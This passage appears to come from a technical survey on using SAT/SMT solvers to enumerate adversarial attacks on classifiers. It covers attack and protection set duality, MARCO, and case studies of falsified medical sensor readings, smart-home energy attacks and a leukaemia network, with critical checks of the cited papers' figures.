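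A solver's answer also includes variables the analyst doesn't need, such as those that count altered readings or record which polygon edges a ray crosses. Projected enumeration leaves them out. The analyst names the relevant variables, and the solver lists each combination of their values that appears in at least one solution. Projecting the tree's formula onto the access variables gives five attack sets, and projecting it onto the leaf variables gives two attack regions.

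*Disjoint Projected Enumeration for SAT and SMT without Blocking Clauses* (Spallitta, Sebastiani and Biere, 2024) presents solvers that do this for both SAT and SMT formulas. For an SMT formula, the solvers list the truth values of the comparisons instead of the numbers, so the list is finite even if the readings are real numbers. The tree contains three comparisons, $H>95$, $P>140$ and $O\le 92$, abbreviated here as $h$, $p$ and $o$. An attacker with a 10% budget can produce all eight combinations of their truth values, and five of these cause an alarm.

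Partial assignments, which leave some variables unset, shorten the list further, because one that sets $m$ of $n$ variables stands for $2^{n-m}$ complete assignments. The tree's two attack regions are the partial assignments "$h$ is true", which covers four of the five alarm combinations, and "$h$ is false, $p$ and $o$ are true", which covers the fifth.

The condition that $h$ is false keeps the second region from overlapping the first. Without it, the second region would contain 342 whole-number inputs, 72 of which also belong to the first. The overlap may not matter to a defender who only wants to know the dangerous ranges, but adding up the region sizes would give 1,854 attack points instead of 1,782. Spallitta and colleagues' solvers always produce disjoint assignments, so adding the sizes gives the correct count.

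### Listing without blocking clauses

After each choice, a solver works out which other values its clauses now force, and every added blocking clause slows this down. Spallitta and colleagues point out that a full enumeration may need exponentially many blocking clauses, which can also exhaust memory.

Their solvers use chronological backtracking instead. A solver sets variables one at a time. When it finds a solution, it returns to its most recent free choice, reverses it and continues. By then it has covered all the assignments under the original choice and never revisits them, so it needs no clause to exclude them.

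With a 10% budget, the tree outputs "alarm" exactly when $(h\vee p)\wedge(h\vee o)$ is true. A search can then go as follows:

1. The solver sets $h$, $p$ and $o$ to true, one after the other. Both clauses hold, so this is a solution.
2. It goes back through the variables to see which ones it can leave open. It can leave $o$ and $p$ open, because $h$ satisfies both clauses. It then has to keep $h$, and it records "$h$ is true".
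3. It reverses $h$. With $h$ false, the two clauses force $p$ and $o$ to be true, and the solver records this as the second solution.
4. It has no free choice left to reverse, so the list is complete.

By itself, chronological backtracking can spend a long time in parts of the search space that contain no solutions. Ordinary solvers escape from them by finding the cause of each contradiction and adding a clause that prevents it from recurring. Spallitta and colleagues combine the two techniques in a solver that analyses contradictions in this way but still goes back only one level at a time, so it keeps track of what it has already searched.

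With this method, the solver cannot shorten a solution by dropping a value it has reversed, because that value separates the new solution from earlier ones. The second solution for the tree therefore has to include "$h$ is false", even though setting blood pressure and oxygen to false is enough whatever the heart rate is. Spallitta and colleagues give an example in which a solver that drops such values alternates between the same two solutions forever.

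For projection, the solver must also set the relevant variables first, so that it never has to keep an irrelevant one just to separate two solutions. For SMT formulas, a second program checks that the chosen truth values are compatible, since $H>95$ and $H\le 92$, for example, cannot both hold. In tests on 1,910 SAT formulas, the new solver finished every one within 20 minutes, while the best solver that relied on blocking clauses finished 1,699.

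Another option is to compile the formula into a diagram in which each path gives a partial solution and no two paths overlap. A decision tree already has this form, so a single pass over its leaves is enough to list its attack regions.

### Attack sets and protection sets determine each other

A defender can use attack regions to find which false values are dangerous, but needs minimal attack sets to see directly which sensors matter. Researchers in formal explanation, who use solvers to explain a classifier's output, study these sets as contrastive explanations and the minimal protection sets as abductive ones. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) introduced the versions of these explanations restricted to a given distance, which correspond to an attacker who can change the input only by that much.

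A set $S$ of features is an attack set if some attack point differs from the true input only in features in $S$, though not necessarily in all of them. Any set that contains $S$ is therefore also an attack set. A set $P$ of features is a protection set if no attack point agrees with the true input on all of $P$ or, equivalently, if the features outside $P$ do not form an attack set.

A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one member of each set in the family. It is minimal if no smaller part of it does the same. The duality theorem has two halves:

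- The minimal protection sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal attack sets.
- The minimal attack sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal protection sets.

Ignatiev and colleagues proved this for features that can take any value, building on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems. Huang and Marques-Silva extended the result to limited distances.

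The proof uses the fact that any set containing an attack set is also an attack set. If $P$ shares no feature with some attack set $S$, then the features outside $P$ include all of $S$ and so form an attack set, which means that $P$ is not a protection set. Conversely, if $P$ is not a protection set, then some attack point agrees with the true input on all of $P$, and the features it alters form an attack set disjoint from $P$. So the protection sets are exactly the hitting sets of the attack sets. Every attack set contains a minimal one, so it is enough to hit the minimal ones, which proves the first half. The second half follows in the same way, because any set containing a protection set is also a protection set.

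The tree and the logistic-regression monitor from earlier sections illustrate the theorem:

| Monitor | Change allowed | Minimal attack sets | Minimal protection sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 10% | $\{H\}$, $\{P,O\}$ | $\{H,P\}$, $\{H,O\}$ |
| Tree | 7% | $\{H\}$ | $\{H\}$ |
| Tree | 5% | none | $\emptyset$ |
| Logistic regression | 7% | $\{H,O\}$, $\{P,O\}$ | $\{O\}$, $\{H,P\}$ |
| Logistic regression | 5% | $\{H,P,O\}$ | $\{H\}$, $\{P\}$, $\{O\}$ |

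No attack exists in the third row, so the empty set is a protection set and the defender does not need to secure anything. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) confirm in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* that the theorem covers this case.

The theorem implies that a feature that forms an attack set by itself belongs to every minimal protection set, as heart rate does in the first row. It also implies that a feature in no minimal attack set is in no minimal protection set, so securing it is never necessary.

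Ignatiev and colleagues state the theorem only for untargeted attacks, because an abductive explanation guarantees that the label stays the same. But the proof above also works for targeted attacks if a protection set only has to rule out the label the attacker wants. It still holds with domain rules and an anomaly detector, since they only remove attack points.

### Finding one minimal set

An attack set is minimal if removing any single feature leaves no attack, because removing several then can't leave one either. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a simple method based on this, called deletion. It starts with every feature free to change, then goes through them one by one, fixing each at its true value and using the solver to check whether an attack still exists. If one does, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, the method frees it again, because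 the attack requires changing it.

For the tree with a 10% budget and the order $H$, $P$, $O$, the method runs like this:

| Feature to fix | Features still free | Attack? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ | $P$, $O$ | yes | leave $H$ fixed |
| $P$ | $O$ | no | free $P$ again |
| $O$ | $P$ | no | free $O$ again |

The result is $\{P,O\}$. In the order $P$, $O$, $H$, the method returns $\{H\}$. The method discards early features whenever it can, so an analyst who thinks heart rate is the hardest reading to falsify can put it first to look for an attack that doesn't need it.

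Deletion finds a minimal protection set by the reverse procedure. It starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time, fixing a feature again if freeing it makes an attack possible. Testing the features in the order $H$, $P$, $O$ gives $\{H,O\}$.

Deletion needs one solver call per feature, which is slow for images with hundreds of pixels. In their 2024 paper, Izza and Marques-Silva put the features in order and use binary search to find the shortest initial stretch that is an attack set. In the order $P$, $O$, $H$, the stretches are $\{P\}$, $\{P,O\}$ and $\{P,O,H\}$. If one stretch is an attack set, all the longer ones are too, so each solver call can halve the number left to consider.

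Here the shortest such stretch is $\{P,O\}$. Its last feature, $O$, must belong to the minimal set because $P$ alone allows no attack. The search can discard everything after $O$. It then keeps $O$ free and repeats the process on the features before it. Only $P$ is left, and $O$ alone allows no attack, so the result is $\{P,O\}$.

If the minimal set contains $k$ of $m$ features, binary search takes roughly $k\log_2 m$ calls. For a set of three among 1,000 features, that is about 40 calls at most, compared with 1,000 for deletion. Binary search loses its advantage when minimal sets are large. On one network for handwritten digits, Izza and Marques-Silva found sets averaging 186 pixels, and binary search needed 1,235 calls on average, while deletion would have needed 784, one per pixel.

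Their main algorithm, SwiftCXp, therefore spreads the work over many processors and tests several stretches at once. When few features remain, it can also take a group of them and test separately whether an attack is possible without each one. If every feature in the group is needed, the algorithm accepts the whole group into the minimal set in one step.

Both methods can also start from an attack that the solver has already found, allowing only the features altered in that attack to vary. Izza and Marques-Silva discarded up to 60% of the pixels at the outset this way for handwritten digits, but almost none for traffic signs.

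### Listing both families with MARCO

An analyst can list the minimal attack sets by running the blocking loop and shrinking each set before blocking it. Once the list is complete, the analyst can use the duality theorem to compute the protection sets. But there can be exponentially many minimal attack sets, so the loop may never finish, leaving the analyst without a single protection set. Marques-Silva describes an algorithm that finds both kinds of set during the same run. It adapts MARCO, which was originally used to list minimal sets of contradictory constraints.

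MARCO uses a SAT solver alongside the solver that looks for attacks. The SAT solver's formula, the map, keeps track of which combinations of features MARCO has yet to explore. It has one variable $u_i$ per feature, which is 1 if the feature is free and 0 if it is fixed at its true value. At the start, the map has no clauses. Each round has the following steps:

1. The SAT solver picks any combination that satisfies the map. If there is none, MARCO stops.
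2. The other solver looks for an attack that alters only the free features.
3. If it finds one, the free features form an attack set. MARCO shrinks it to a minimal attack set $S$, reports $S$, and adds the clause $\bigvee_{i\in S}\neg u_i$ to the map. From then on, at least one feature in $S$ has to be fixed.
4. If there is no attack, the fixed features form a protection set. MARCO shrinks it to a minimal protection set $P$, reports $P$, and adds the clause $\bigvee_{i\in P}u_i$. From then on, at least one feature in $P$ has to be free.

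On the tree with a 10% budget, a run can look like this:

| Round | Free features | Attack? | MARCO reports | Clause added to the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $H$, $P$, $O$ | yes | attack set $\{P,O\}$ | $\neg u_P\vee\neg u_O$ |
| 2 | $H$, $P$ | yes | attack set $\{H\}$ | $\neg u_H$ |
| 3 | $P$ | no | protection set $\{H,O\}$ | $u_H\vee u_O$ |
| 4 | $O$ | no | protection set $\{H,P\}$ | $u_H\vee u_P$ |
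| 5 | no combination left | | | |

After round 4, the clauses contradict each other. The second requires $H$ to be fixed, so the last two require both $O$ and $P$ to be free, which the first forbids.

Each round except the last reports a new set. A combination that satisfies the map contains none of the attack sets already found, so any attack set inside it is new, and the same holds for protection sets. The algorithm therefore takes one round for each minimal attack set and each minimal protection set, plus the last round. The SAT solver's choices affect only the order in which the sets are found. If it tends to leave features free, attack sets usually come first, and if it tends to fix them, protection sets usually do.

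The finished list is also complete. Suppose MARCO had missed a minimal attack set $T$. When MARCO stops, every combination violates some clause of the map, including the one in which exactly the features of $T$ are free. If that clause came from an attack set, $T$ contains that set. Since $T$ is minimal, the two are equal, so MARCO did list $T$. If the clause came from a protection set, all the features in that set are fixed, so $T$ allows no attack, which contradicts its being an attack set.

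MARCO does not require the attack-finding solver to handle blocking clauses, because they all go into the map. Huang and Marques-Silva say their methods need a solver that can fix chosen features at their true values, reports only real attacks, and finds an attack whenever one exists. The last requirement rules out fast heuristic methods, since missing one attack can hide several attack sets. Suppose a heuristic fails to find the attack through $P$ and $O$ when only those two are free. MARCO then reports $\{H\}$ as a protection set, and the new clause $u_H$ excludes every combination in which $H$ is fixed. As a result, MARCO misses the attack set $\{P,O\}$ unless it found that set in an earlier round.

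A solver timeout causes less trouble if the program handles it correctly. When shrinking a protection set, the program should treat a timeout as if an attack exists and keep the feature fixed. The result is still a protection set, though perhaps not a minimal one. When shrinking an attack set, it should treat a timeout as if no attack exists and keep the feature free. In both cases the resulting clause may be weaker than it could be, but it excludes nothing wrongly, so the list can still be complete, though it may contain redundant sets. A timeout in step 2 is more serious because it leaves unresolved whether the free features form an attack set, so the program cannot safely exclude the combination.

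### Finding the smallest set

A minimal attack set is not always a smallest one. For the tree with a 10% budget, $\{P,O\}$ is minimal, but $\{H\}$ is smaller. The size of the smallest attack set is the least number of readings an attacker has to falsify.

An optimising solver can find a smallest attack set directly. In Izza and Marques-Silva's version for MaxSMT, which is MaxSAT extended to numbers, the hard constraints require a wrong label and a change within the budget. Each soft constraint requires one feature to keep its true value. In the best solution, the features whose soft constraints fail form a smallest attack set. The formula printed in the paper has $\kappa(x)=c$ where it should have $\kappa(x)\neq c$. With the printed formula, the solver would return the unaltered input.

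The duality theorem offers another way. The program keeps a list of protection sets, computes the smallest set that hits them all, and asks the solver whether this is an attack set. If it isn't, the features outside it form a protection set, which the program shrinks and adds to the list. For the tree, a run can go as follows:

- The list starts out empty, so the smallest hitting set is the empty set. It allows no attack, and shrinking the set of all three features gives the protection set $\{H,O\}$.
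- The program picks $\{O\}$ to hit $\{H,O\}$. It allows no attack, and the features outside it form the protection set $\{H,P\}$.
- The smallest set that hits both $\{H,O\}$ and $\{H,P\}$ is $\{H\}$. It allows an attack, so the search ends.

No smaller attack set exists, because every attack set has to hit all the protection sets on the list. This method can finish long before the list is complete.

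To find a smallest protection set, the program swaps the two roles and collects attack sets instead. An attack set needs only one altered input as evidence, so a solver can search for the set and the input together in a single optimisation query. A query of this kind cannot express the condition that a protection set must withstand every permitted input, so the hitting-set method is the usual choice here.

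### When the attacker's budget grows

If the attacker can make larger changes, every attack set remains an attack set, but a minimal one may stop being minimal. For the logistic-regression monitor, $\{H,P,O\}$ is minimal at 5% but not at 7%, where $\{H,O\}$ is enough. Huang and Marques-Silva give a similar example with two features. The monitor has three minimal protection sets at 5%, two at 7% and one at 10%, which contradicts their claim that the number never falls as the distance grows.

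The minimal attack sets already found stay minimal if the attacker gains access to more sensors or can alter more readings at once, as long as the limit on the size of each change stays the same. A version of SHChecker that listed attacks could therefore keep its blocking clauses when it added these resources. If it raised the limit on the size of changes, it would have to start with new clauses, but it could save some work by shrinking the old attack sets again instead of searching from scratch.

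## What complete searches have found in trained models

Some algorithms can list every attack, but researchers who search trained models often stop before the list is complete. Some collect examples until they see a pattern, and others look only for the most harmful attack. What a published result proves therefore depends on where the search stopped.

### SHChecker's data and models

Haque and colleagues tested the first version of SHChecker on two datasets in March 2021 and added a third in their April 2024 journal paper.

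The first dataset is synthetic and shares its name with the security framework for medical devices described in *HealthGuard* (Newaz, Sikder and colleagues, 2019). Each record has eight readings, from heart rate to blood alcohol, and one of six labels for the patient's condition. SHChecker's list of example devices cites separate databases for most of the vital signs. If the synthetic readings came from those databases, the readings in one record may not fit together as they would in a real person.

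The second dataset, from the University of Queensland, contains vital signs from 32 patients under anaesthesia at the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Haque and colleagues dropped the measurements that did not correlate with the labels, which left 26 of 49. Each of the 58 labels is a combination of up to four alarms. The third dataset is the Pima diabetes dataset. The paper's charts show four of its features: glucose, blood pressure, insulin and "PF". "PF" is probably the pedigree function, a score for family history that no sensor measures.

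| Dataset | Features | Records | Tree accuracy | Logistic regression accuracy | Neural network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthGuard | 8 | 17,000 | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| Queensland | 26 | 209,115 | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| Pima diabetes | 4 | 768 | 79% | 75% | 66% |

The neural networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 30 neurons. The tree was the most accurate model on all three datasets, so the main experiments use it. The 99% on the Queensland data may overestimate its accuracy, because each patient supplied about 6,500 records on average. If records from the same patient appeared in both the training and test data, the tree would probably do worse on a new patient.

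Haque and colleagues paired the tree with the DBSCAN anomaly detector. DBSCAN separated the clusters better than k-means on the first two datasets, but did worse on the diabetes data by two of their three measures.

### One false reading and three more to hide it

The main case study concerns a HealthGuard patient whose correct label is "high cholesterol". The attacker wants the system to output "high blood pressure" instead. SHChecker first attacked the tree alone and then the tree together with the detector:

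| Reading | True value | Attack on the tree | Attack on tree and detector | Change in the second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 122.94 | 122.94 | 120.33 | −2.1% |
| Systolic pressure | 75.98 | 73.46 | 81.86 | +7.7% |
| Diastolic pressure | 153.56 | 153.56 | 149.67 | −2.5% |
| Blood oxygen | 93.2 | 98.5 | 98.5 | +5.7% |

The first attack alters two readings and the second alters four. (The paper's text gives the systolic change as 7.17%, but the values in its table imply 7.73%.) Haque and colleagues also report that no attack on the tree can succeed by altering only one reading.

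The paper prints the tree's rules in full, and they contradict that last finding. They contain six thresholds, and the only one that either attack crosses is the oxygen threshold of 94.005. No threshold lies between 73.46 and 75.98, so the false systolic reading in the first attack has no effect on the label. Raising the oxygen reading from 93.2 to 98.5 would have changed the label by itself. Either the printed rules belong to a different tree, or SHChecker missed an attack that needs only one sensor.

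The printed rules also explain the second attack. The false oxygen reading changes the tree's label, and the other three changes make the readings look normal for a patient with high blood pressure. If this interpretation is right, the detector raises the number of sensors the attacker needs from one to four, a larger increase than the paper reports.

This patient's printed systolic pressure is lower than the diastolic, which is impossible. The paper gives a diastolic pressure of 150 as an example of an irrational measurement. The two columns appear to be swapped, because the tree compares the reading labelled "diastolic" with 140.46, and 140 is a common limit for high *systolic* pressure. With the labels exchanged, the patient's pressure is about 154 over 76, which is high but realistic.

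### Eight false readings during surgery

On the Queensland data, SHChecker found an attack that alters eight readings by between 2.1% and 9.9%. The correct output is two alarms, one for a pause in breathing and one for a high volume of air breathed per minute. The attack keeps the first alarm but replaces the second with three others: low blood pressure, low carbon dioxide in the breath, and too much sevoflurane, an anaesthetic gas. Staff who believed the sevoflurane alarm might reduce the anaesthetic during an operation.

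None of the eight altered readings measures carbon dioxide. The tree has learned which readings tend to accompany a low-carbon-dioxide alarm, so an attacker can trigger that alarm without changing the carbon dioxide reading. A monitor that compared this reading with a fixed limit would avoid this error.

The count of eight readings may also overstate the attacker's work, because an attacker might need to compromise only two devices. Two of the readings are arterial blood pressures, and the other six are measurements of DES, ISO and SEV (sevoflurane) in the air breathed in and out. The paper expands DES as a measure of haemoglobin and ISO as "isoelectric", but on anaesthesia monitors they normally stand for the gases desflurane and isoflurane. One gas analyser usually measures all three gases, and one arterial line supplies both pressures.

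### What SHChecker's attack counts mean

Haque and colleagues also counted attack vectors as they let the attacker make more and larger changes. On the HealthGuard data, an attacker can succeed by altering one reading, and they found three attack vectors when changes are limited to 10%. The count reaches 28 when the attacker can alter all eight readings by up to 30%. On the diabetes data, it never exceeds two.

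The chart for the Queensland data starts at 19 compromised sensors, although the case study found an attack using eight. The horizontal axis therefore probably shows how many readings the attacker is allowed to alter, or the chart covers different goals from the case study.

The paper defines an attack vector as a set of measurements. The number 28 could refer to minimal attack sets, but it cannot be the number of all attack sets for one patient and goal. If one reading is enough, so are all 128 sets of readings that contain it.

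SHChecker may instead have counted the label changes an attacker can achieve. Its published algorithm stops at the first attack for each goal, and six labels allow 30 changes, so 28 would be nearly all of them. This also fits the diabetes data, where two labels allow two changes. But a chart comparing classifiers on the HealthGuard data has a scale that runs to 40, which would be unnecessary if the maximum were 30.

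The paper also does not report how many patients the counts cover. The increase from 3 to 28 is good evidence that a larger budget allows more attacks, but the totals cannot be compared with those from another tool.

### Noise that misleads a leukaemia classifier

In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) used a model checker to study a neural network that diagnoses patients. A model checker is a program that searches a system's possible states for a *counterexample*, a state that breaks a stated rule. Here the rule was that the network's output must match the patient's true diagnosis, so a counterexample is a pattern of input changes that causes a wrong diagnosis. The researchers call these changes noise because the search covers random measurement errors as well as deliberate attacks.

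The network distinguishes two types of leukaemia. Naseer and colleagues selected the five most informative of the 7,129 genetic measurements per patient in its data. The network has six input nodes, one hidden layer of 20 neurons and two outputs. It correctly classified all 38 training samples and 32 of the 34 test samples (94%).

The search starts with a wide range of noise and narrows it until the model checker proves that no counterexample remains. Every test sample that the network classified correctly kept its classification under all noise of up to 11% in either direction. Some samples lay close to the boundary between the diagnoses, while others kept their classification even under noise of 50%.

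The proof covers only whole-percentage changes, so it doesn't cover a change of 10.5%, though it would be surprising if that caused an error when neither 10% nor 11% did. With five measurements and 23 possible values for each, from −11% to +11%, there are about 6.4 million patterns per patient. A computer could run such a small network on all of them, so the model checker would have an advantage only with more inputs or finer steps.

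Naseer and colleagues then collected counterexamples at higher noise levels, using the loop that blocks one attack point at a time. They say they aimed to find enough examples to study the network's weaknesses, not to search exhaustively.

About 70% of the training samples had the same diagnosis, and noise was more likely to make the network misclassify patients with the rarer one. The paper attributes this to the imbalance, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from one network and a few dozen patients. The paper does not report retraining the network on balanced data, which would have been a more direct test.

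The counterexamples also suggested which inputs matter most. More of them increased the second input than decreased it, and none increased the fifth. Increasing the fifth input probably pushes the network towards the correct answer. If this input had no effect, any counterexample would still work after the input was increased or decreased, so a long list should contain both kinds of change. The list was incomplete, however, so a few counterexamples that increase the fifth input may exist.

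*Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, June 2023) presented FANNet+, a successor to FANNet. It reduces the number of states and divides the input range into smaller parts, which made the analysis up to 8,000 times faster and allowed networks with about 80 times as many parameters. FANNet+ also automatically collects counterexamples in a large database, which provides more cases for drawing conclusions about sensitive inputs and biased training data.

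### Violating ranges in a house-price model

The boxes that Sato and colleagues extracted from their house-price model in April 2019 together contain every violation, which is a stronger guarantee. Besides the living-area and maximum-price rules described earlier, Sato and colleagues checked whether every predicted price is above 50,000. The model broke this rule, and the search found two boxes of violations after 1,097 calls to the solver. Their combined volume is less than 1% of the volume of the original box for the living-area rule.

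One of the two boxes shows the effect of a missing domain rule. It requires a total living area between 7,283 and 7,948, with at least 6,585 above ground and at least 2,495 in the basement. The last two add up to at least 9,080, so if the total includes both, as it normally does in house-sale records, no real house can fall in this box.

Sato and colleagues limited each feature to its range in the training data but did not require the areas to add up. One more equation in the formula would have kept these impossible houses out of the results. A filter built from this box would do no harm, since it would reject only impossible houses.

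### The costliest attack on a smart home

An attacker who wants to do the most damage needs only one very good attack. *SHATTER* (Haque, Ngouen and colleagues, 2023) applies SHChecker's approach to finding one. The target is a home's heating, cooling and ventilation system, which adjusts the airflow according to who is in each room and what they are doing. The attacker falsifies this information to make the system waste energy, and can also switch on appliances with inaudible voice commands.

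An anomaly detector learns how long each occupant usually stays in a room after arriving at a given time. Haque and colleagues cluster these pairs of arrival time and length of stay, and draw a convex hull around each cluster. An attacker has to invent a schedule of movements whose pairs all fall inside these hulls. The attacker can switch on an appliance only when the occupants are unlikely to notice, for example when no one is in the room.

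The data come from two real homes with two occupants each, recorded every minute for a month. The number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of minutes, and a day has 1,440, so SHATTER divides the day into ten-minute windows. It finds the costliest schedule for each window and joins the results.

The table compares the monthly energy cost of SHATTER's attacks with that of attacks from BIoTA and a greedy method. BIoTA is an earlier framework from the same group that assumes a detector with fixed rules. The greedy method always sends the occupant to the most expensive room and keeps them there as long as the detector allows. The attackers facing a DBSCAN or k-means detector know all of its training data.

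| Attack | Detector | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIoTA | Fixed rules | $775.83 | $518.50 |
| SHATTER | DBSCAN | $549.58 | $299.69 |
| SHATTER | k-means | $745.04 | $454.61 |
| SHATTER with appliances | DBSCAN | $674.51 | $359.72 |
| Greedy | DBSCAN | $517.51 | $307.06 |

According to the paper's introduction, a learned detector reduces the impact of attacks by 50%. The reduction in total cost ranges from 4% to 74%, depending on the house, the detector and how much the attacker knows. For House A with DBSCAN, it is 29%, but the totals include the $244.69 that the system would have cost without an attack. The reduction in the extra cost alone is about 43%, which is closer to the 50% in the introduction.

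The introduction also claims that switching on appliances increases the impact by 20% compared with BIoTA. In the results section, however, the increases of 23% and 20% are relative to SHATTER's own attack without appliances. Even with appliances, SHATTER's attacks cost the homes less than BIoTA's, but they evade the learned detectors, which catch 60% to 100% of BIoTA's attacks.

The K-means detector mostly scored better than the DBSCAN detector at recognising BIoTA's crude attacks, but it let through much costlier attacks from SHATTER. K-means keeps the outliers that DBSCAN discards, so its hulls are larger and leave the attacker more room.

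The costs in the table are not the highest possible. In House B, the greedy method found a costlier schedule than SHATTER did against the same DBSCAN detector, so joining the best ten-minute windows can miss the best overall schedule. A defender can treat SHATTER's figure as damage an attacker could cause, but not as an upper limit.

Haque and colleagues also tried an attack on a physical 1/24-scale model of the house, with light bulbs in place of the occupants and appliances. The false readings increased energy use by 78% in an experiment based on one hour of data.

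### Recent work with other aims

Some methods in current intrusion detection research produce convincing attacks without trying to list them. *NetDiffuser* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to create network traffic that deceives a neural-network detector. It enforces the rules that real traffic must obey, much as constraints do for tabular data.

In medicine, *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* adapts STRIDE, a method in which analysts check each part of a system for six types of threat, such as tampering or denial of service. Used at the design stage, before anyone has trained a model, this can reveal threats outside the classifier, including conventional cyberattacks. It does not calculate which false readings would change a diagnosis, but a hospital could use it to decide which sensors an attacker might reach and then give those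 limits to a solver that does.

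## How far complete enumeration scales

Listing every attack takes time because the solver has to answer each query and because there may be many attacks to list. These two factors are largely independent. The solver can spend a long time on a single query and find that no attacks exist. It can also answer each query easily for a model that has too many attacks to store.

### Hard queries and long lists

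Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed attack by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving a 3-SAT formula. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* notes that Katz and colleagues' proof matches each solution of the formula with exactly one violating input. As with tree ensembles, the hardness result concerns the worst case.

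The list can be too long even if every query is easy. Suppose a linear classifier has 30 features with equal gains, and an attacker needs to change any 15 of them. To answer a query, a program only has to count the features that the attacker can change. But every group of 15 features is a minimal attack set, and there are

$$\binom{30}{15}=155{,}117{,}520$$

of them. A program that printed 1,000 sets per second would take about 43 hours. No classifier with 30 features can have more minimal attack sets, because Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that no larger family of groups exists in which none contains another. Listing the minimal protection sets instead hardly helps, since every group of 16 features is one, which makes 145,422,675.

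### What SHChecker's run times measure

Haque and colleagues report the size of SHChecker's formulas in clauses. They varied the number of sensors from 8 to 16 on the HealthGuard data and from 26 to 30 on the Queensland data.

| Encoded model | HealthGuard | Queensland |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 5,104–5,465 | 56,689–59,124 |
| Logistic regression | 2,148–2,196 | 172,608–172,840 |
| Neural network | 2,652–2,820 | 178,962–179,134 |
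| Anomaly detector | up to about 1 million | up to about 2.4 million |

(The range for the HealthGuard tree leaves out the 16-sensor version, for which the paper prints 897 clauses, probably by mistake.)

The classifier's size depends much more on the number of labels than on the number of sensors. With $L$ labels and $n$ sensors, all ten clause counts for logistic regression equal $50L(L+1)+Ln$. On the Queensland data, which has 58 labels, the first term accounts for 99% of the clauses. This term probably comes from the approximated softmax, which logistic regression does not need. Comparing every pair of scores directly would take 1,653 inequalities instead of 171,100 clauses, but the total would barely change because the detector is much larger than the classifier.

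With 30 sensors, the solver took slightly more than five minutes, probably to find one attack. SHChecker's published algorithm returns at most one attack per call, and Haque and colleagues conclude from this time that an attacker could strike a patient whose readings change slowly, which takes only one attack. Their chart for the Queensland data shows up to about 21 attack vectors. At five minutes per call, listing all 21 would take nearly two hours, including the final call that returns "unsatisfiable". A patient also has 57 possible wrong labels, so even one query for each would take almost five hours.

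Building the detector's constraints took up to about 6 hours with 16 sensors and 30 hours with 30 sensors, much longer than solving them. The polygons are the same for every patient, so the analyst builds the constraints once per trained detector but runs the solver for every patient and goal. The 30 hours may also be due more to the program than to the method, since it wrote 2.4 million clauses in that time, or about 22 per second, which is very slow for a computer.

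Haque and colleagues call limited scalability the framework's main shortcoming. They found that the solver's running time rose quickly with the number of sensors and also rose with the size of the changes the attacker can make.

### Lists for tree ensembles

Ignatiev and colleagues measured how long complete enumeration takes for boosted trees. For each of 3,755 predictions, they searched for every altered input that changes the label while changing as few features as possible. Features could take any value, and all values between two neighbouring thresholds counted as one. They compared the time this took with the time needed to find a single minimal attack set.

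| Task | Mean time | Median time | Unfinished after 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minimal attack set | 0.78 s | 0.18 s | 0 |
| All closest altered inputs | over 51.9 s | 2.2 s | 428 |

The completed lists had between 1 and 17,697 entries, with a median of 19 and a mean of 118. Enumeration hit the time limit for about 11% of the predictions. Minimal attack sets had only two features on average, so the longest lists probably come from the many intervals per feature. For example, two features with 100 intervals each allow 10,000 combinations. A list of all attacks would be longer, because these lists leave out any attack that changes more features than necessary.

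At 0.78 seconds per set, the 155 million sets of the 30-feature example would take almost four years.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used VoTE to divide the whole input space of ensembles with trees of depth 10 and counted the resulting regions. The number of regions grew exponentially with the number of trees, although each added tree multiplied it by less than the one before. It stayed far below the theoretical maximum because many combinations contain leaves that contradict each other.

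VoTE is reported to be practical for up to 25 trees when the model has few inputs. In one test, random forests with six inputs predicted whether two vehicles would collide. Checking the region around each of 3,000 test inputs took 56 seconds with 20 trees of depth 10 and 42 minutes with 25 trees of depth 20. When the larger forest was trained on noisy data, the check took almost 15 hours.

Images have too many inputs for complete enumeration. Even if each of an image's 784 pixels can take only two values, there are $2^{784}$ altered images. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore allowed changes only inside a window of 5 × 5 pixels, which they moved across the image. Their results don't rule out attacks that change pixels too far apart to fit in one window.

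### Lists for neural networks

Finding even one minimal attack set for a neural network that classifies images can take minutes. Izza and Marques-Silva tested five networks, two for traffic signs and three for handwritten digits. With 30 processes running in parallel, their SwiftCXp algorithm took between 18 seconds and 16 minutes on average, depending on the network. Sequential binary search reached the four-hour time limit in every test on three of the networks, and in 20% and 35% of the tests on the other two.

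For the slowest network, a query took 19 seconds on average and a minimal attack set contained 572 pixels. Even for the digit network, where minimal attack sets average 186 pixels, there are about $10^{185}$ groups of that size. Only some of these groups can be minimal attack sets, but even a tiny fraction would be far too many to list.

Faster solvers shorten each query. Researchers compare such solvers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which uses common file formats and comparable hardware. Eight teams took part in the 2025 competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition again compared speed and scalability (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural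 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Izza and Marques-Silva designed their program to work with any solver from the competition, so it runs faster when the solver does, but the list stays the same length. Doubling the solver's speed halves the time for the 30-feature example. Adding two features, so that an attacker needs 16 of 32, makes the list 3.9 times as long.

The networks in these studies are tiny compared with the largest language models, for which complete enumeration is nowhere near feasible. Ignatiev and colleagues encoded networks with 273 to 1,121 parameters, and Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000, while the largest language models have more than a trillion.

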